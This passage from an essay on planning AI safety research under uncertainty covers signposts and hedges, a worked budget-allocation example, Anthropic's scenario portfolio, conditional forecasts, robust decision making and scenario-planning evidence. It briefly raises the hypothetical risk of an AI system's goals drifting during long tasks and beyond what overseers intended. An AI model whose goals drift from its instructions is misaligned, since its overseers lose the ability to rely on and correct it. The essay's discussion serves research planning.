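| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The most widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement. The Schema figure also needs caution, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a stronger setting and kept the better result.

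For goal drift, though, the Provider Adapter score is probably more relevant. OpenAI says that its products keep the model's reasoning and summarize long conversations, so this harness is closer to how people will use the system. Besides remembering its moves, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so ARC-AGI is no longer evidence that AI systems learn poorly from context.

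None of this shows that any system's goals have drifted. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent real-world complexity. Working out how a game works is also different from revising the concepts that define one's own goal, and one could not tell from the score whether a system had done so. The scores also do not settle the argument about sequential reasoning, which was separate from the benchmark.

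It isn't clear whether the team would still defer the problem of goal drift. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 paper "remains the best place to read our overarching vision". This endorses the plan as a whole and predates Astra's results, so it is not a decision to keep deferring goal drift despite them.

The speed of the change matters more than the exact scores. Scores on the same harness rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in two months or less, and a new line of safety research takes much longer than that. By the RAND test, a team that expected so little warning should have started some work on goal drift before the signpost appeared. A modest first project could compare agents that learn partway through a long task that a term in their instructions is ambiguous with agents that are told at the start. If the two groups behaved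 alike, the deferral would look more reasonable than the benchmark scores alone suggest.

### How much to spend on a hedge

The invented laboratory can show how large such a project should be. If the laboratory ignored disconnection, problem A, on networks that stay connected, was worth 10 units, and problem B, on networks that are often disconnected, was worth 2. At a 20% chance of disconnection, A was worth 8.2 and B was worth 4. Suppose the laboratory can divide its budget between the two problems.

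Suppose also that results grow with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget produces half of the full result. This is plausible if researchers try their best ideas first. If B gets a share *b* of the budget, A gets 1 − *b*, and their full values are V_B and V_A, then

Expected result = V_A √(1 − b) + V_B √b

At the best split, an extra dollar adds as much to one problem as to the other. Otherwise the laboratory could do better by moving a dollar. Taking the derivative of each term gives

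V_A / (2√(1 − b)) = V_B / (2√b)

Rearranging and squaring both sides gives b / (1 − b) = V_B² / V_A². The shares therefore follow the squares of the values:

b = V_B² / (V_A² + V_B²)

If the laboratory ignores disconnection, B should get 4/104 of the budget, or about 4%. If the chance of disconnection is 20%, B should get 16/83.24, or about 19%. B's share grows fivefold although its value only doubles, because the rule squares the values and A becomes less valuable.

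| Share for B | Result if networks stay connected | Result if they are often disconnected | Expected result at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 4% | 10.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| 19% | 9.9 | 6.2 | 9.1 |

Raising B's share from 4% to 19% lowers the laboratory's result by about 0.3 units if networks stay connected and raises it by 2.8 if they don't. Going from nothing to 4% adds more to the expected result than going from 4% to 19%, although it takes about a quarter as much money.

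The laboratory also does not need a precise forecast. The best share for B is 10% if the chance of disconnection is 10%, and 32% if it is 30%, but spending 19% on B comes within about 1% of the best possible result in either case. Forecast errors matter more when the laboratory funds only one problem, because a small change in the forecast could move the whole budget to a different problem.

The square-root relationship between spending and results is itself an assumption. If results were proportional to spending, the laboratory should, as before, put everything into A until the chance of disconnection reached 42%.

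### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic made a similar argument without numbers in *Core Views on AI Safety*, which it published in March 2023. It did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three kinds of scenario and the work that each called for:

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely enough to prevent a catastrophe | Concentrate on misuse and on the social effects of AI, and help people benefit sooner |
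| Intermediate | A catastrophe is possible, and preventing it takes a great deal of scientific and engineering work | Develop and test better ways to make systems safe |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can reliably control systems more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and warn the world, so that people do not build such systems |

Anthropic took what it called a portfolio approach. It thought signs of a pessimistic scenario might appear suddenly and be hard to spot, so it proposed to act as if that scenario were still possible until it had good evidence otherwise.

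Some of the research is useful in more than one scenario. For example, if researchers learn to read a model's internal workings, they may be able to correct dangerous goals in the intermediate case. In the pessimistic case, the same method could provide evidence that training had failed. It would serve as both a hedge and a source of signposts. The portfolio is harder to judge than the laboratory's because Anthropic gave no probabilities for the scenarios and no budget for each kind of work.

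People at Anthropic still treat the difficulty of alignment as an open question. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that current models were fairly well aligned, but that the hardest parts of the problem, such as overseeing systems whose work people cannot check, had mostly not arisen yet. On this view, good behaviour in today's models does little to rule out the harder scenarios.

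Anthropic has changed what it promises to do in a bad case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A fair argument for the change is that a company that stops while its rivals continue may achieve little. But a promise to act at a signpost is useful mainly because it is hard to abandon when the time comes. Others whose plans relied on the pause now need another hedge.

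### Forecasts that depend on a signpost

A team can use conditional forecasts to decide which of several possible signposts to watch. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI were conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

Suppose the invented laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that a large satellite operator will cancel its network within two years. Its forecasters put the chance of disconnection at 50% if this happens and 7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent with the overall estimate of 20%:

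0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7% ≈ 20%

By the rule of squared values, the laboratory should raise B's share from 19% to 62% if the operator cancels and reduce it to about 8% if the operator does not, so the operator's decision is a signpost worth watching. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a trade magazine will predict more disconnection, and that this would raise the forecast only to 25%. B's share would then be 25% if the magazine made the prediction and 17% if it didn't. The laboratory would hardly change its plans in either case, so it doesn't need to follow the magazine.

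Asking these questions in advance also makes it harder to explain a signpost away. If Shah and colleagues had written in 2025 that a given score on ARC-AGI would double their estimate of the risk from goal drift, readers would know how to interpret Astra's score.

Conditional forecasts are less useful for choosing shaping actions. Forecasters might say that a catastrophe is more likely if companies spend a lot on safety, because companies would spend more if they saw danger coming. This would not mean that the spending caused the danger. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If the satellite operator never cancels, nobody can find out whether 50% was a good estimate.

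### Plans that work in many futures

When experts can't agree on probabilities, analysts can use robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The method starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it does badly, change the plan to cope with them, and run the model again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

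Lempert and David Groves (2010) describe how a water agency in southern California used the method. The agency's existing plan worked in many futures but tended to fail when rainfall declined, climate change reduced the water it could import, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could see what to monitor and what its backup measures had to cover without knowing how likely this combination was.

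A common way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result possible if the future were known. To minimize its largest possible regret, the laboratory would spend about 58% of its budget on B. It would then get 8.0 units if networks stayed connected and 9.8 if they didn't, about 2.2 short of the best in each case.

The 58% share is far more than the 19% from the earlier calculation because the regret calculation ignores probabilities. It treats disconnection as a serious prospect, however unlikely people think it is, and this can lead to a poor choice. If the chance of disconnection really is 20%, the 58% share has an expected result of 8.3 units, barely better than spending nothing on B.

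Robust decision making is better used to find out which disagreements matter. The 19% share is better than the 58% share as long as the chance of disconnection is below about 34%, so experts who put that chance anywhere from 5% to 30% can agree on the smaller hedge. But like the expected-value calculation, the method covers only futures that somebody thought to include.

### Evidence on scenario planning

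Shell's planners worked with scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of several possible futures. Dewar and colleagues recommend them for thinking of hedges. Researchers have tested whether scenarios improve people's judgment, with mixed results.

People usually give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. The wider ranges were an improvement if the students had been overconfident.

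Working through scenarios can make people overestimate how likely they are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports that political experts who had considered several scenarios, such as ways in which Canada might break up or stay together, gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Each story made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts did not lower the others to match. In the laboratory's case, a vivid story about disconnection might raise the director's estimate from a correct 10% to 30%. B's share would then rise from 10% to 32%, and the expected result would be about 4% lower than it could be. This loss is small for one hedge, but a team that imagines a dozen failures in vivid detail may overestimate all of them.

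In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues studied experienced planners instead of students. The planners changed their opinion of an investment according to how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered. They also came to favour more flexible investments, but did not consistently become less confident. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts and production decisions* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found a case in which scenarios harmed people's decisions about how much of a product to make.

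The studies suggest that scenarios help people notice possibilities and value flexibility, but are a poor basis for estimating how likely each one is. The participants made their judgments within a few hours or days, whereas Shell had to wait years to learn whether its precautions were worthwhile. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

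A research funder could run a longer trial by asking a randomly chosen half of its new projects to write down their signposts and hedges at the start. After five years, it could check how many projects in each half had changed direction when their assumptions failed. It would also have to count the projects that changed direction unnecessarily.

### The cost of too many hedges

The square-root rule can make hedging look better than it is, because it assumes that even a tiny project produces something. Real projects often have a starting cost, such as hiring a specialist or building equipment, before they produce any results. Suppose each problem has a fixed starting cost, and the laboratory divides the rest of its budget by the same rule. At a 20% chance of disconnection, working on both problems is still better if each costs 10% of the budget to start. If each costs more than about 16%,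 the laboratory should work only on A.

The number of hedges also matters. Suppose the laboratory finds eight assumptions that might fail, each with a hedge that, like B, is worth 4 units, and every project costs 10% of the budget to start. The expected result is 7.8 units with A alone and 8.3 with A and two hedges, which is the best the laboratory can do. With A and all eight hedges, starting costs take up 90% of the budget and the expected result falls to 4.4.

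Planning takes time, and ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, so Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider one failure at a time unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. They report that business planners find more than six alternative futures unwieldy.

A team with signposts needs fewer hedges at a time, because it can postpone any precaution for which it expects enough warning. It can also look for work that covers several failures at once, as Anthropic hopes to do by studying models' internal workings. Laboratories in the same field can divide the hedges among themselves. If eight laboratories each take on one, each pays only one extra starting cost. But they have to agree on who does what, or they may neglect a hedge as the Army neglected the network in Future Combat Systems.
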